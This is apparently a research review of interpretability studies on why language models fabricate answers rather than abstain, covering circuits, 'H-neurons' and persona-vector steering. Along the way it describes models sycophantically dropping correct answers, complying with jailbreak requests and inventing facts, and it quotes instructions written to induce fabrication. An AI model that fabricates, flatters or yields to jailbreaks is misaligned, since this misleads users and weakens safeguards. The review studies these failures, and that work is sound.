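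The average for the abstaining components depends heavily on two models. Removing these components changed 52.9% of decisions to an answer in Llama 3.2 3B and 44.8% in Phi-4-mini. Across the other eight models, removing them changed an average of 9.2% of decisions to an answer and 9.5% to an abstention. So for most of the models, the removals provide little evidence that these components promote abstention.

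### Does the signal come too late?

The evidence that the decision happens late comes from adding up the contributions layer by layer. The running total rose through the first 80% of the layers, both for questions the models answered falsely and for questions on which they correctly abstained. It then fell sharply below zero for the correct abstentions, while for the false answers it kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers and then fell without reaching zero.

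Answering and abstaining components differ less in their positions. Sixty per cent of the way through the layers, answering components were ahead of abstaining ones in all ten models, but by less than two to one in six of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average abstaining component came four to five layers after the average answering component, or 14% of the model's depth. In Gemma 3 4B, the gap was less than one layer, or 2% of the depth.

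A late contribution also doesn't necessarily mean that the model detected the problem late. The running total includes only each component's direct effect on the two logits, so if an early attention head detected that an answer was missing and activated a late MLP, the effect would appear as the MLP's contribution. *The Hydra Effect* also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the logit of whichever token has the highest one. When that token begins an answer, this general tendency would look like a late contribution towards abstaining.

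Experiments that edit the middle layers suggest that a signal there can determine whether a model answers or abstains. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, gave Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B passages with questions, and told them to reply "unanswerable" when the passage lacked the answer. Near the middle of each model, they added or subtracted the difference between its average activity on unanswerable and on answerable questions. When they added it at the highest strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting it reduced these rates to 19.4% and 2.0%. The edit thus controlled whether the models abstained, largely regardless of whether the passage contained the answer.

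Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, ran a test closer to fabrication. They computed a direction from 64 pairs of questions that differed only in whether they named something real or fictional. Adding this direction in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made the model abstain more, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Random vectors had no effect. Another language model judged the full responses, so the result does not depend on the opening token.

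Itai and colleagues also produced a fabrication by subtracting a direction computed from harmful and harmless requests, rather than one for missing knowledge. They asked who played Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film "When We First Met". In its written reasoning, the unedited model did not recall such a character. The edited model described her as a main character and named an invented actress, Emily Lacey. The directions for harmful requests and fictional names had a cosine similarity of 0.19 at the layers where each worked best, but they apparently overlap enough for one to affect the other. An edit may therefore cause fabrication by weakening a general tendency to decline, without changing how familiar a name seems.

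Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a larger overlap in six models in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. The directions for the two kinds of refusal were most similar between 25% and 50% of the way through the layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.70–0.79, and signals specific to each kind became prominent later. They suggest that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. However, they kept only questions that all six models handled correctly, so their results describe successful abstentions. The signal could still appear late when abstention fails.

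### Unanswerable questions and missing facts

Nguyen and colleagues limit their claim to unanswerable questions. A question about an obscure basketball player is different, because it has an answer that the model doesn't know. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found that probes on five models separated answerable from unanswerable questions with AUROCs of 0.97–0.99, but grouped questions that the model answered wrongly with those it answered correctly. A model could therefore have a strong internal signal that a question is unanswerable but only a weak one that it lacks a particular fact. The two abilities may still overlap, since one of Wagner's probes also distinguished questions about invented countries from questions about real ones, with an AUROC of 0.76.

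Part of such a signal may reflect the wording of the questions. On SelfAware, the benchmark Wagner used, a simple classifier given only the question's words reached an AUROC of 0.87. On questions from a web forum, some of which rested on false premises, the same kind of classifier reached only 0.59. Internal signals reached 0.69–0.78 on the forum questions, which was better than the classifier but far worse than their results on SelfAware. Nguyen and colleagues do not report a wording-only comparison for their benchmarks.

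Neither of the two cases that they examine in detail is a clear hallucination:

- Llama 3.2 3B was asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. It replied that data sharing and patient engagement could. KUQ labels the question unanswerable, but the reply is reasonable.
- Ministral 3 3B read that many of Labour's key figures had not returned to the Scottish Parliament, and was asked whose key figures had returned. It replied that Labour's had not, which agrees with the passage.

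Incorrect or debatable labels also affected the study by Lavi and colleagues, who examined 100 of their detector's errors and attributed 26 to wrong labels.

In the Ministral case, the circuit's contributions added up to −5.22, in favour of abstention, but the rest of the model contributed about +6.6, leaving a margin of +1.37 in favour of answering. This fits the idea that other influences can outweigh a signal for abstention, but those influences came from outside the circuit that is meant to explain the decision.

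Relying on opening tokens is a smaller problem in unedited models, where the sign of the margin matched the full response in 97.6% of cases. The match could be worse after an edit. For example, Kazei found that when an edit made Qwen3-1.7B's responses begin as abstentions, only about a third of them went on to abstain.

### Information that a model may not use

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the residual stream must carry information about answerability, since the margin separates the two kinds of question. This is correct, but the information need not be a signal to abstain that fails to stop the model from answering.

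Tiwari and colleagues showed the difference in Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. When they removed SAE features that a truth probe relied on but that had little influence on the model's output, 6% of the answers changed. Removing the same number of features that mattered to both the probe and the output changed up to 27%, while removing random features changed 1%. All the responses remained valid. Many of the features the probe relied on therefore had little effect on the model's decision.

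*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) found neurons that predicted hallucinations in medical answers, but editing them did not reliably change whether the answers were correct. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) steered seven models along directions taken from probes and corrected no false answers. Both studies tested whether editing produced correct answers, which a signal that the model lacks knowledge cannot supply, so they are weaker evidence about abstention.

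### A policy trained on the circuit

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small neural network to read the contributions of the circuit's components and decide whether the model should answer. This policy was right on 81.4% of the test questions, 12.2 percentage points more than the model's own margin. It reduced false abstentions from 32% to 13%. The published accuracy and recall figures imply that false answers fell much less, from about 30% to 25%, with large differences between benchmarks:

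| Benchmark | Accuracy | False answers | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 70.7% → 92.3% | 35% → 8% | 24% → 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 66.5% → 74.5% | 42% → 39% | 25% → 12% |
| MuSiQue | 70.4% → 77.4% | 12% → 26% | 47% → 19% |

The policy prevented most of the false answers only on KUQ. On MuSiQue, where the models had been too cautious, it more than doubled the number of false answers.

The average AUROC also rose, from 0.782 to 0.864, so a better threshold cannot explain the whole gain. The components therefore contain information about answerability that is lost when the model adds their contributions together. This is the study's best evidence for control failure. But the policy, unlike the models, learned from labelled examples what each benchmark counts as unanswerable, so the models may have lacked the benchmark's standard rather than failed to act on a standard of their own.

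A policy trained on the same number of random components was right only 69.4% of the time, so the choice of components mattered. The researchers had selected the circuit's components partly because their contributions differed between the two kinds of question, so some advantage was to be expected. HaMI, an existing detector that uses whole internal states instead of the circuit, reached 79.2%.

The policy also worked on SelfAware and HotpotQA, two benchmarks not used in its training. It improved on the margin for all ten models and for two larger ones with 27 and 35 billion parameters, by an average of 6.9 points. It therefore does not depend on one benchmark's wording, although both new benchmarks again test unanswerable questions rather than facts that a model lacks.

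## Neurons associated with hallucination

The commit-abstain circuit consists of whole attention heads and MLP layers. Gao and colleagues instead looked for individual MLP neurons that contribute more when a model answers falsely. They found a small set in each of six models and named them H-neurons. When they made these neurons more active, the models became more likely to accept false premises, give up correct answers and help with harmful requests. They conclude that hallucination is one result of a general tendency to comply.

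H-neurons predict false answers to factual questions, and other researchers have reproduced this result. The evidence that they cause fabrication is much weaker, because most of the original tests measured compliance and two later groups found no clear benefit from switching such neurons off.

### Choosing the neurons

Gao and colleagues started with TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept 1,000 questions that the model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without abstaining. This selection did not separate arbitrary guesses from fixed mistakes, because a question could qualify as wrong whether the model gave ten different wrong answers or repeated the same one.

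GPT-4o then marked the tokens that state the answer, leaving out filler such as "The answer is". For each token, the researchers measured how much of the MLP layer's output came from each neuron:

contribution = length of the neuron's output vector ÷ length of the layer's whole output vector

Suppose a neuron's fixed vector is (0.6, 0.8) and its activity is 0.5. Its output is then (0.3, 0.4), which has a length of 0.5. If the layer's whole output is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, the neuron's contribution is 0.5/5, or 0.1. An activity of −0.5 gives the same contribution, although it moves the residual stream in the opposite direction.

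A logistic regression then multiplied each neuron's average contribution by a weight, added the results and converted the total into a probability that the answer was false. The positive examples were the answer tokens of false responses. The negative examples were the answer tokens of correct responses and the filler in both kinds of response, so a neuron that was active in every sentence or during every factual claim would not help distinguish the two sets.

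These models have hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and an ordinary regression would give almost all of them some weight. Gao and colleagues therefore added an L1 penalty, which charges for the absolute size of every weight θ:

training loss = prediction error + λ × (|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …)

A neuron gets a nonzero weight only if that weight reduces the prediction error by more than the penalty on it. The H-neurons are those with positive weights. They make up less than 0.1% of the neurons in every model, and Llama 3.1 8B has only about nine among roughly 459,000.

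The number λ controls how many neurons are selected. The researchers chose the value that maximized the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons switched off. Including TriviaQA performance helps exclude neurons the model needs for ordinary answers. It also means that good TriviaQA performance after switching off H-neurons would partly reflect how the researchers selected them.

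### Detection in six models

To test the classifiers, Gao and colleagues sampled one new response per question and kept equal numbers of false and faithful responses, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The questions came from the general sets TriviaQA and NQ-Open, the biomedical set BioASQ, and a set about invented things, such as who manufactures the medicine "volor pri octacap". The table gives the percentage of responses classified correctly, with figures in brackets for classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

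| Model | H-neurons per 100,000 | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 35 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 1 | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18 | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
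| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

H-neurons did better than random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and by 14 to 20 percentage points on TriviaQA. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B on questions about invented things, where H-neurons were right 43.1% of the time, compared with 50.6% for random neurons. The paper nonetheless describes H-neurons as better in every model and setting. The exception matters because these are the only questions in the table for which every false answer is clearly a fabrication.

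The other models' high scores on questions about invented things are hard to interpret. A faithful response to a question about a nonexistent medicine has to abstain or question whether the medicine exists. A classifier can therefore succeed by telling answers from abstentions, which differ in wording as well as in truth. A classifier using random neurons in Mistral 7B was right 80.9% of the time on these questions, 19 percentage points more than on TriviaQA, which suggests that the two kinds of response were easy to tell apart.

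The classifiers also use activity from the answer itself. By that point the model has already begun to answer, so the results do not show whether H-neurons influenced the decision to answer instead of abstaining. Testing that requires editing the neurons' activity.

### Scaling the neurons up and down

Gao and colleagues multiplied the activity of the H-neurons by factors from 0, which switches them off, to 3 while the models ran. They measured the effect on four benchmarks:

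| Benchmark | What the model receives | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | A question with a false premise, such as one about a cat's feathers | Answering without correcting the premise |
| FaithEval | A passage containing made-up information, and a question about it | Giving the answer that the passage supports |
| Sycophancy | An objection to the model's answer, asking whether it is sure | Replacing a correct answer with a wrong one |
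| Jailbreak | A harmful request, worded to get around safety training | Giving harmful information |

Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor on all four. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of the scaling factor, as seems likely from the paper's graphs, tripling the neurons' activity raised compliance by about 6 points in the smaller models and 5 in the larger ones. The increase was not always steady. In Gemma 3 4B, for instance, sycophancy rose and then fell, which the researchers attribute to strong scaling pushing the model's internal states outside their usual range.

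They report no comparison with scaling random neurons. This is a serious omission, because a general disturbance could make a model overlook a false premise or abandon a correct answer. Disturbance is less likely to explain the rise in harmful responses, because an incoherent response would not normally contain harmful information.

### The argument for over-compliance

The evidence for over-compliance is that H-neurons contribute more to false answers than to correct ones, and that increasing their activity makes a model go along with the prompt in several situations that have little to do with missing facts. Gao and colleagues infer that the neurons represent a general tendency to comply, and that a model hallucinates when this tendency leads it to supply the answer a user expects. They compare the model to people who lie to be liked.

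This argument needs a further step, which is that the neurons' activity makes a model invent answers it would otherwise withhold. The four benchmarks mostly do not test it:

- On FaithEval, the model is choosing between a passage and its own knowledge. The benchmark's normal scoring treats the answer that follows the passage as correct, so what Gao and colleagues count as over-compliance is also what the benchmark's designers asked for.
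- The sycophancy test begins with a correct answer, so the model had the information and gave it up under pressure.
- A harmful response can be entirely accurate.

FalseQA comes closest, because a model that describes a cat's feathers is inventing details about something that does not exist. But the model probably has the information it needs to reject that premise, whereas it has no such information when asked about an unknown basketball player. The researchers had already collected questions about invented things for the detection test, but they do not report how scaling the neurons changed the answers to those questions.

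The method of selecting the neurons also fits poorly with the interpretation that they represent compliance. Every response in the training data, true or false, gave the user an answer. A neuron that only tracked compliance would be equally active for both, so it would not have helped the regression separate true responses from false ones. For the neurons to represent compliance, the push to comply would have to be stronger when the model lacks the fact. They could instead respond to weak support for the answer being written, and scaling them could then affect compliance through some other mechanism.

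Gao and colleagues acknowledge that simply suppressing or amplifying these neurons is not enough to control hallucination, and that it remains difficult to reduce hallucination without making a model less helpful.

### Evidence from base models

Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers they had trained on chat models, unchanged, to the corresponding base models to find out when H-neurons arise. They made the base models answer questions by ending each prompt with "Answer:" and stopping generation at the first line break. The classifiers predicted false answers better than chance in all six models on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ. In the two Mistral models, the AUROC on TriviaQA was above 0.86.

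The researchers also measured how much chat training had changed each neuron's input and output weights, and ranked all the neurons from 0 (most changed) to 1 (least changed), so a typical neuron would rank 0.5. H-neurons had an average rank of about 0.97 in Mistral Small and more than 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models. Chat training therefore changed H-neurons much less than typical neurons in Mistral Small, but perhaps only slightly less in the other models.

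These results are good evidence that a signal associated with false answers exists before chat training. Gao and colleagues attribute it to pretraining, which rewards fluent text whether or not it is true, a view they consider consistent with the statistical theory of Kalai and colleagues. A base model has not been trained to please users, so if the same neurons predict its errors, they are probably responding to something other than a tendency to comply with requests, such as weak recall.

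The base-model test measured only prediction, so it does not show that the neurons affected compliance before chat training. A neuron can gain a new effect without its own weights changing if later layers begin to use its output differently. Naboulsi's results on fabricated citations also suggest that post-training can greatly increase fabrication, even if some of the relevant signals existed before it.

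### Transfer to other kinds of question

If H-neurons represent a general tendency, a classifier trained on one subject should work on others. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested this in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They selected neurons separately for general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code, and tested each classifier on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 when the training and test subjects matched and 0.563 when they differed, with a large drop in every model.

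Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. However, only the general-knowledge questions, from TriviaQA, required a free-form answer. The legal and science questions were multiple choice, and in the other three tasks the model sorted a text into two or three categories. A model that labels a neutral financial news item "positive" has made an error, but it has not hallucinated in the sense of inventing a fact.

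The main exceptions were science and law, the two subjects between which classifiers transferred best, with average AUROCs of about 0.70 in one direction and 0.72 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both subjects require structured reasoning, but the question format may also explain it, since these were the only two multiple-choice tests.

In one model, the classifier trained on code had an AUROC of only 0.21 on moral judgement, so it tended to mark correct answers as false. The researchers took this as evidence that the same neurons accompany errors in one subject and correct answers in another. The low score could also occur if the classifier had learned to recognise which label the model chose. For example, if a model is usually wrong when it answers "yes" about code and usually right when it answers "yes" about morals, a classifier that only detects "yes" would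 do well on code and worse than chance on morals. The moral test for that model also contained only 66 responses.

The classifiers transfer better between sets of ordinary factual questions. In *H-Neurons*, classifiers trained on TriviaQA remained useful on biomedical questions. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) found the same in Gemma 3 4B, where a classifier trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.87 on BioASQ and 0.72 on NQ-Open. A classifier trained on BioASQ scored only 0.63 on TriviaQA. The signal therefore seems to extend across some kinds of factual recall but not to every kind of mistake.

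### Why the selected neurons are partly arbitrary

Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a version for medical use. Between two and nine neurons were enough to predict errors on each of three question sets. In Gemma, the AUROC was 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open. But they found that the regression could easily have selected other neurons, because of how an L1 penalty treats neurons that carry the same information.

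Suppose neurons A and B are active together. During false answers, A contributes 1.00 and B contributes 1.05, and during correct answers both contribute nothing. To recognise a false answer, the classifier needs to add 2.1 to its score. It could do so in three ways:

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Added to score | L1 cost (sum of weights) | L2 cost (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.10 | 4.41 |
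| 0 | 2.00 | 2.1 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.05 | 2.1 | 2.05 | 2.10 |

Using B alone gives the same prediction with the smallest L1 penalty, so the regression gives A a weight of zero and only B becomes an "H-neuron". With a slightly different sample of questions, A might contribute 1.05 and B 1.00, and the regression would select A alone, even though the neurons' effects on the model's output had not changed. An L2 penalty, which grows with the square of each weight, is smallest for the same prediction when the regression uses both neurons.

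Real neurons in Gemma behave much like this. Of 22 neurons selected across the three question sets, 19 correlated more strongly than 0.7 with at least one neuron that the regression had left out. When Cavus and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty and took the same number of top-ranked neurons, the two selections shared 25% of their neurons on BioASQ, 10% on TriviaQA and none on NQ-Open.

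They also repeated the L1 selection on resampled data and compared the selections by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both selections divided by the number in at least one. For example, two selections of ten neurons that share six have a similarity of 6/14, or 0.43. The average similarity was 0.47 for TriviaQA, 0.69 for BioASQ and 0.45 for NQ-Open. Vaddi and Vaddi had found an average of 0.47 when they changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training.

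A few neurons were selected for more than one question set or model. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 was selected in Gemma for both TriviaQA and BioASQ, and in MedGemma for BioASQ. No neuron was selected in Gemma for all three question sets. Cavus and colleagues suggest the recurring neurons as targets for further experiments but did not edit them individually.

This problem affects what an edit can show, but not detection, since A and B predict false answers equally well. If B is an H-neuron and A is not, switching off B leaves A active, and the model may behave almost as before even if the pair strongly affects its answers. It may also be that A influences the output and B is only correlated with A. Cavus and colleagues propose comparing H-neurons with their close correlates, which would be a stricter control than random neurons, but have not yet done so.

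### Switching the neurons off

If H-neurons cause hallucination, switching them off should reduce it. Cavus and colleagues tested this on 500 questions per condition, with five random seeds. The table shows the percentage of answers that their automatic judge marked correct. The random neurons came from the same layers as the H-neurons.

| Model and questions | Unedited | H-neurons off | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons |
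|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

Switching off Gemma's H-neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, seemingly the opposite of what the theory predicts. However, the drop does not by itself show that the model fabricated more, because the judge counted every explicit refusal as a wrong answer. The lower accuracy could reflect new false answers, new abstentions or both.

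The same rule, which counts abstentions as errors, would hide a benefit. Suppose the unedited model answers 496 of 1,000 questions correctly and 504 falsely. Switching off the neurons makes it abstain on 24 questions it had answered correctly and 100 it had answered falsely. Accuracy falls to 47.2%, as in the experiment, even though false answers have dropped by about a fifth. The over-compliance explanation predicts a change of this kind.

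The rule also affects how Cavus and colleagues selected their neurons. They labelled a question "hallucinated" if none of the ten responses was correct, so the label could include questions on which the model abstained every time. Their neurons may therefore partly distinguish answers from abstentions, and the very high AUROC on BioASQ might depend on this.

The comparison with random neurons is weaker evidence than the researchers suggest. They report that editing random neurons did not reproduce the effect, but their significance test compared switching off the H-neurons with leaving the model unedited. In Gemma, switching off the H-neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and editing random neurons lowered it by 1.4. In MedGemma, editing random neurons raised accuracy by twice as much as switching off the H-neurons lowered it. Doubling the H-neurons' activity also lowered accuracy in both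 models, so any disturbance of these neurons may do slight harm. The researchers did not check whether the edit reduced the models' general abilities.

Vaddi and Vaddi found almost no effect when they scaled the neurons by factors from 0 to 3 in three models, with 200 questions for each of the six subjects. Switching off the neurons selected for a subject raised the error rate on that subject by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activity lowered it by 0.06 points. Neither change was distinguishable from chance. They conclude that H-neurons are useful for diagnosis but too few to control hallucination.

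Most of Vaddi and Vaddi's tasks required the model to pick from a fixed list of answers, so an edit that made it more willing to abstain would have had little chance of reducing errors. Their results are therefore good evidence that the neurons have little influence on which answer a model chooses, but they provide less evidence about whether it answers at all, which is what over-compliance is supposed to affect.

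### Neurons linked to false citations

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest report that editing neurons can both increase and reduce hallucination, in this case of academic references. The researchers asked nine models for references on 50 computer science topics, without a search tool. They checked 108,000 references against a database of publications and, where the result was unclear, against the web. Author names were the least reliable part. When asked for 15 references at a time, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave the right authors for 13% and the right title for 40%.

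Chen and colleagues looked for neurons in this model separately for each part of a reference, such as the authors, title or year. They used the same kind of contribution score as in *H-Neurons* but selected neurons with an elastic net and stability selection, which makes the choice less arbitrary. An elastic net combines L1 and L2 penalties, so correlated neurons are more likely to stay together. Stability selection keeps only neurons that the regression picks repeatedly on different samples of the data.

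Amplifying the selected neurons increased errors, while suppressing them made the references more accurate, some parts of them more than others. Switching off random neurons brought no such improvement. The improvement is more informative than the increase in errors, because many kinds of damage could make references worse but few would make them better.

It is less clear that these neurons support over-compliance. The required format had a slot for every part of each reference, so the model had little opportunity to abstain, and the edits mainly changed what it wrote in those slots. Suppressing a neuron cannot give a model information it never learned, so where the edit replaced a wrong author with the right one, the model must have had at least partial information about the paper and had failed to retrieve it before the edit.

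Probes on the same model also suggest that errors in different parts of a reference have separate causes. A probe trained on one part had an AUROC of 0.81–0.92 on that part but only 0.46–0.59 on the others. A general tendency to satisfy the user would presumably affect authors, titles and years alike. The low scores may overstate how separate the causes are, though, because a probe trained on people's names could fail on years just because names and numbers produce very different activity.

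### Whether single neurons are sensible units to edit

These experiments all assume that a neuron's role is consistent enough for editing it to be meaningful. Many researchers doubted this and moved to SAEs and transcoders, but recent work has made neurons look more promising. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that they could describe a model's computation about as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that most neurons in a Qwen model have a single role or one that far outweighs the rest.

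Anthropic published two related studies in November 2026. The first, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), examined what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two questions with little in common, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron promotes the word "John", which appears in both answers. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

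The "John" neuron promotes the word "John" when its activity is negative. Gao and colleagues' contribution score discards the sign, so it would be the same for positive activity of equal strength, which has the opposite effect on the output. An H-neuron could therefore make one kind of response more likely in some false answers and less likely in others. Multiplying its activity by 3 would strengthen both effects.

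Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. This may help explain why switching off a handful of H-neurons had so little effect on accuracy. Single neurons can still be useful for steering. In the companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, and these neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

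Gao and colleagues selected neurons by how well they predicted errors and how well the model performed on TriviaQA without them. Neither they, Cavus and colleagues, nor Vaddi and Vaddi report which words the neurons promote. Knowing this would help distinguish the possible explanations. Neurons that promote agreement or the opening words of an answer would fit over-compliance, while neurons that promote common names or dates would fit a model that makes likely guesses when recall fails.

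## Steering a general tendency to invent

The edits described so far act on signals about particular names and questions, or on components and neurons that researchers found using such questions. Other experiments steer a model along a much broader direction. In the best-known case, Chen, Arditi, Sleight, Evans and Lindsey treated hallucination as a character trait and computed one direction for it. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) reports that adding this direction makes a model start to invent information. However, they computed it from responses the model gave when they told it to invent things, so it may encode something like an instruction, and ordinary false answers may have a different cause. Their experiments on training partly answer this objection.

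### Computing the vector

A persona vector is a direction in the residual stream associated with a trait such as malice, flattery or humour. The method starts from a written description of the trait, which for hallucination describes a model that makes up facts to appear knowledgeable when it is uncertain. An automated procedure then writes pairs of opposing instructions and a set of questions likely to bring out the trait.

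*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reuses the hallucination prompts and prints all five pairs. One instruction tells the model to "make up a plausible answer rather than admitting uncertainty", and its counterpart tells the model to acknowledge its limits and never fabricate. Other instructions to invent ask for elaborate explanations of unfamiliar people and events, or for precise-sounding dates and statistics. In this version, each instruction to invent begins by telling the model it is a "Hallucination assistant".

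The model answers the same 20 questions under each of the ten instructions, which gives 100 responses of each kind. The researchers average the residual stream at a chosen layer over the tokens of each response, then over all responses of each kind. They subtract the honest average from the inventing average to get the hallucination vector. Because the questions are the same for both kinds, activity related to their topics should largely cancel out. The Anthropic researchers found that the vector worked best at layer 16 in both models they tested, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

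### How well the vector induces invention

A second language model reads each question and answer and scores, from 0 to 100, how far the answer fabricates facts to appear knowledgeable. It also scores coherence, because strong steering can ruin the text. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) reports that, with the vector for evil, a strength of 2 suited a Qwen model but produced garbage in two other models. The fabrication and coherence scores are not fully independent, because Izawa and colleagues describe the coherence score as covering an absence of hallucinations. An answer might therefore lose coherence points for being invented.

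Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B while the instruction not to fabricate was still in the prompt. For each level of coherence from 80 upwards, they found the highest hallucination score the model could reach, then averaged these scores. In Llama, adding the vector to the residual stream after the MLP, as the Anthropic researchers had done, gave an average of 26.4. Adding it after the attention heads of the same layer gave 56.3. In Qwen, the best result was 69.0, from an edit to only three attention heads. The same edit with a vector for humour gave 60.7.

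Both models could therefore invent things in fairly coherent text even when explicitly told not to. Newer models respond similarly to steering. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) computed vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. They found that steering raised hallucination, exaggeration and flattery more than most other traits. They argue that steering has its largest effects on behaviour that a model's training has discouraged.

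The three heads in Qwen contributed most to the vectors for all six traits that Izawa and colleagues studied, including evil, humour and defeatism. Three heads in Llama had the same role. The hallucination vector therefore seems to act partly through components that help a model adopt any persona or style, whether or not it has the relevant facts.

Of the six vectors, only the hallucination vector lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by more than 0.5% when used for steering. It may interfere with recall, or it may make a model choose wrong answers on purpose, but a test score is not enough to tell which.

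### Training on flawed data

The Anthropic researchers also studied finetuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. They built some datasets to induce a particular trait and others that simply contained mistakes. Models trained on wrong answers to mathematics problems hallucinated more and also became more malicious and more inclined to flatter. Across the datasets, the change in each trait correlated strongly with how far training had moved the model along that trait's vector.

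Researchers can use the vector against such a change in two ways. The simpler one is to subtract it whenever the model runs after training. This reduced the unwanted traits but also lowered MMLU scores. The other, called preventative steering, is to add the vector during training and stop afterwards.

Adding a hallucination vector during finetuning can help prevent a model from learning to hallucinate. Suppose the model can reproduce the flawed answers in its training data only if its internal state lies 3 units further along the vector. Ordinary finetuning changes the model's weights until they produce those 3 units, and the change remains after training. If researchers add the 3 units during finetuning, the weights don't have to produce them and so change little in that direction. When the researchers remove the addition, the model's state returns to roughly where it began.

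Anthropic reports that preventative steering limited the growth of all three traits, with little or no loss on MMLU. This suggests that the models kept their general knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that they still wrote well, because Izawa and colleagues found that MMLU scores could remain stable at steering strengths that had already made a model's text incoherent. MMLU also requires an answer to every question, so it would not show whether a model had become worse at abstaining.

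The vector can also identify harmful training data before training. The researchers measure how far each response in a dataset lies along the vector, then subtract the same measurement for the model's own response to the same prompt. If the dataset's response lies at 7 and the model's own at 5, the difference is 2, and training on the dataset's response should push the model towards the trait.

They tested this on a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Models trained on responses with a large difference hallucinated more than models trained on randomly selected responses, even after another language model removed the responses that openly displayed the trait. Many of the responses that promoted hallucination answered a vague request without asking what the user meant.

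### Does the vector encode an instruction?

The toy model from the introduction, which answers if a name's familiarity exceeds its unfamiliarity, shows what could be wrong with inferring the cause of natural errors from this vector. Suppose its state has a third number that is high when someone has told the model to invent things, and that also counts towards answering:

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Told to invent | Score |
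|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest instruction | 1 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Instruction to invent | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Difference (the vector) | 0 | 0 | 4 | |

Adding the vector (0, 0, 4) makes the model answer questions about any obscure name, although the name seems no more familiar than before. When a model fabricates without being instructed to, its third number may be zero. In that case, the vector would induce fabrication very reliably but have nothing to do with the model's ordinary errors. The scoring cannot detect this problem because the judge sees only the question and the answer, and these could look the same whether the model was following an instruction or was mistaken.

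The finetuning results are the Anthropic researchers' best evidence that the vector represents more than an instruction in the prompt to invent things. Models trained on wrong answers to mathematics problems were not told to invent anything, yet hallucination and movement along the vector increased together. The results from real conversations are also hard to explain if the vector represents only such an instruction. It must at least capture a state that a model can enter without one.

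That state could still be a general tendency to make things up. Training a model to give wrong answers may teach it the same behaviour as telling it to give them, without affecting its ability to recognise what it doesn't know. In a forum post about *Persona vectors*, the researchers write that it is "unclear" why their vectors generalise beyond the original responses. They suspect that a persona persists over many tokens, so its recent expression predicts its expression in the near future. To be linked to ordinary errors, the vector would still have to be more active before an unedited model's false answers than before its correct ones.

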